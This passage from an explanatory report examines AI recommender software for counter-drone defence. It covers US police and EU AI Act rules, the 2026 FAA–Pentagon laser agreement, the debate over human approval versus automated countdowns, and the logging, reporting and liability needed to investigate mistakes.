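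Under the rule, a senior official approves each operation and its limits in a signed plan, and may not operate the equipment in it. A prison or power station can have a standing plan for up to 365 days, during which its assumptions about what is on the ground may become outdated.

Just before acting, the certified officers closest to the situation must judge that this particular drone is a credible threat. Earlier drone flights at the same place can support the judgement but aren't enough without some current sign of risk. A certified operator must then carry out the action personally, and supervising an uncertified colleague doesn't count. Uncertified staff may still monitor sensors and prioritise threats, much as a recommender does. A countdown that launches an interceptor when nobody answers seems to break the rule on certified operators, because none has carried out the action. If so,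 the police have a stricter standard than an air base does under Directive 3000.09.

The rule on choosing a countermeasure also differs from the expected-loss formula. Officers must use the least disruptive means that is effective, and must not act if that would endanger the public more than the drone does. Police won't have missiles, but the earlier example shows the difference. With an even chance of a radio link, the formula ranked the missile ahead of the interceptor drone. The rule would favour the interceptor, which does far less collateral harm, if a 60 per cent chance of success counts as "effective". A 70 per cent threshold would rule it out. The rule sets no threshold, so whoever configures a police recommender will have to choose one.

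The government also keeps a list of approved systems, which it is expanding in stages. Under the rule's definition, the list identifies each system by make, model and hardware version. A software update can completely change a recommender's advice without changing any of these, so the list needs the software version as well.

### A European example

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the recommender at the air base. It classes AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water as high-risk, which might include a recommender used to protect a power station. Since most EU countries allow only the military or specialised police to stop drones, such a recommender would mostly advise staff on whether to shelter and whom to call.

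Article 14 of the act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

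The act addresses automation bias more directly than the US directive does, but the study of air traffic controllers suggests that awareness of it may not be enough.

### The laser agreement of 2026

The FAA closed airspace after each of two February laser shots in Texas, near El Paso and Fort Hancock, showing what happens when one agency sets limits without another. Customs and Border Protection had used the laser near El Paso without notifying the FAA. Ding reports that the military must formally notify the FAA of any counter-drone action in US airspace.

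The Pentagon and the FAA then arranged tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico for the weekend of 7 and 8 March, to address the FAA's safety concerns. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that it had finished its safety assessment after observing demonstrations of the laser, and that it had signed an agreement with the Pentagon. It found that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft with proper safety controls in place. Both the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security use the laser, according to *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026).

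The announcement doesn't list the controls. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) describes the agreement as allowing pre-approved use under defined conditions, which would reduce the need for emergency closures. This is plausible, but the FAA's statement mentions only continued coordination.

On the night of 25 to 26 August, the military used a laser to shoot down three drones it attributed to cartels. CBS News' *U.S. military uses laser to shoot down 3 cartel drones* identifies the weapon as the Army Multipurpose High Energy Laser. The FAA's April statement doesn't name the model the agency assessed, so outsiders can't confirm that it was this one. By then the public record contained a completed assessment, a signed agreement and a promise to coordinate, but none of the conditions under which a crew may fire. A recommender would need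 those conditions as numbers, such as how far an aircraft must be from the beam.

In November five departments (Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice) signed a broader agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone equipment. They did not publish its text either. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* reports that the FAA will assess the risks of proposed systems and recommend ways to reduce them. If the FAA wants more protection, it can restrict the airspace. Nothing in the public descriptions gives it a veto over the equipment, so its strongest remedy may still be to close the airspace, as it did in February.

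None of this would have prevented the two mistakes, because the crews in Texas misidentified their targets. The assessment covered the laser's danger to passenger aircraft, and a laser that is safe for them can still destroy a friendly drone.

### The dispute over human approval

Dominicus, Grigoraș and Mușat, and the students who wrote the 2018 rules would all replace approval of each shot with supervision or full automation, because approval takes too long. Supporters can also argue that the target is a machine, so a wrong shot usually destroys somebody's drone rather than killing anyone. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for supervised defence against materiel rests on similar reasoning.

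Critics made nearly the opposite case on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said the person who gives final approval often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting can make it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

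The witnesses were discussing AI targeting in general, including strikes on people and buildings, where an attacker can often wait, unlike a base with a drone 60 seconds away. Supporters of supervision and the critics both think that approval within a few seconds is a weak check. The supporters would remove it, while the critics want people to have enough time and information to make it effective.

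The ethicist and former officer Joseph Chapa told the hearing that the debate should not be only about how autonomous a system is. For counter-drone systems, the place matters at least as much. Suppose nobody answers in time, and the software must either fire a missile or hold fire. The missile costs 10 points, its debris costs c, and destroying a harmless drone costs another 30. (The earlier threshold of 0.83 used a flat 300 points for any wrong shot.) A hostile drone does 100 points of damage if nobody stops it, and the missile has an 85 per cent chance of stopping it, so firing saves 75 − c. If h is the chance that the drone is hostile, firing is better when

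h × (75 − c) > (1 − h) × (40 + c)

which simplifies to h > (40 + c) ÷ 115.

| Where the debris would fall | c | Firing is better if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| Empty ground | 0 | 0.35 |
| Beside a road | 15 | 0.48 |
| A town | 50 | 0.78 |
| A packed stadium | 75 or more | Never |

The case for supervision is strong over empty ground. The software needs much higher confidence that a drone is hostile over a town, and over a stadium the missile does more harm than it prevents even if the drone is certainly hostile. A commander could therefore draw zones on a map in advance, allow a countdown in the empty ones and require approval in the rest. Some drones over the town will then get through while the operator is still deciding. If the commander can't accept that, adding operators is better than allowing a countdown there.

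The table also holds only if the target is unmanned, and the sensors and software can get that wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also believed their target was unmanned. Near an airport or a flight route, where a mistake could kill everyone on board an aircraft, a countdown is hard to justify for any effector that could hit or blind an aircraft, regardless of what is on the ground.

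### What an investigator would need

Suppose the missile over the houses hits its target, and the debris injures somebody. The operator had 155 seconds and approved the missile after four. The investigators would want these records:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs: tracks, labels, probabilities, age of the flight list | Whether the evidence supported a 0.8 chance of a radio link |
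| Settings in force and their change log | That c was 5, who changed it and why |
| Full ranking | Missile 30, jammer 31 |
| What the screen displayed | Whether the operator could see the near-tie or the houses |
| Response and time taken | Approval after 4 seconds of 155 |
| Software and model version | Whether an update had changed the defeat probabilities |
| Outcome | Where the debris fell |

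Investigators need separate records of the ranking and the display because the two can differ. The software may have calculated a near-tie but shown only the missile, or swapped the order just before the operator pressed the button. All the clocks must agree, or investigators can't tell whether the operator saw a warning before or after approving. They also need recordings of voice calls, since someone may have reported the houses by radio.

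Investigators can replay fixed rules or an optimiser, but learned models are harder to replay. Chapa told the hearing that small changes in the inputs can produce substantially different outputs, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. The site should therefore store the model's original output as well as what is needed to run the model again.

Privacy rules can conflict with this. The US police rule limits how long agencies may keep intercepted drone communications and requires them to document the deletion. An agency could delete the raw signal on time and keep the software's output, such as "radio link detected, 0.8", along with the ranking and the response. Those records would be enough to check the recommendation, but not to check whether the radio sensor was right.

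Existing requirements cover parts of the list. Pentagon guidance in force since September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records help investigators trace how a program was built, but they don't include what the program showed an operator on a particular night.

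Monitoring after deployment looks weaker. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten are a small share of the more than 300 such projects, and some were at an early stage. But a team that hasn't planned for monitoring may not have built the logs either, and logs added after an accident won't contain a record of it.

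### Reporting mistakes

US police must file a report within 48 hours of stopping or confiscating a drone, including any unintended consequences. They must also report twice a year on all their counter-drone operations. When they activate a system to stop a drone, they must notify the FAA within five minutes, and again when the action ends, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. If someone's life is in immediate danger and there is no time to coordinate first, police may act and complete the other notifications within two hours. They must then explain in the report why they used the exception, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

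Reports required only after action against a drone miss most of the software's mistakes. If a recommender proposes shooting at 20 harmless drones and the operators refuse 19 times, the 48-hour rule produces one report. The 19 refusals are the best available warning that something is wrong, and no drone has to be shot down to collect them. A site should log every refusal with a short reason, such as "police drone" or "wrong effector", and have someone review the reasons each week. It should also review some approvals, because operators who accept wrong advice don't know there is anything to report.

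The site needs to share these reports with the maker and other users, because a fault in one copy of the software is probably in all of them. Operators will report less if their reports can be used to discipline them. Aviation has long protected people who promptly report honest mistakes, while still punishing recklessness.

### Maker, commander and operator

Directive 3000.09 places responsibility on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, who must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. It also makes the military services responsible for testing the weapon and certifying its operators. The maker's duties come mainly from its contract. Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can usually avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,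 the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. This last condition gives the maker of a recommender a good reason to disclose known failures in writing.

In the case of the houses, who should answer for what depends on what the records show. If the maker changed the missile's defeat probability in an update without telling anyone, most of the blame is the maker's. If the maker disclosed the change and the base installed the update without retesting, responsibility moves to whoever accepted the update. If the cause was the forgotten 5 points, responsibility lies with the staff officer and with the commander who let one person loosen a limit with no expiry date.

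How much responsibility the operator bears depends on what the screen showed and how much time there was. An operator who had 155 seconds, could see the note "debris: occupied houses" and approved after four seconds bears a lot of it. If the screen showed only "missile 30, jammer 31", the operator could hardly have known that the houses were occupied. If five drones arrived together and the operator had only 3 seconds for each, there was no real chance to check. The commander who chose to run the site that way should then answer for the result, even though the log has the operator's name beside the approval.
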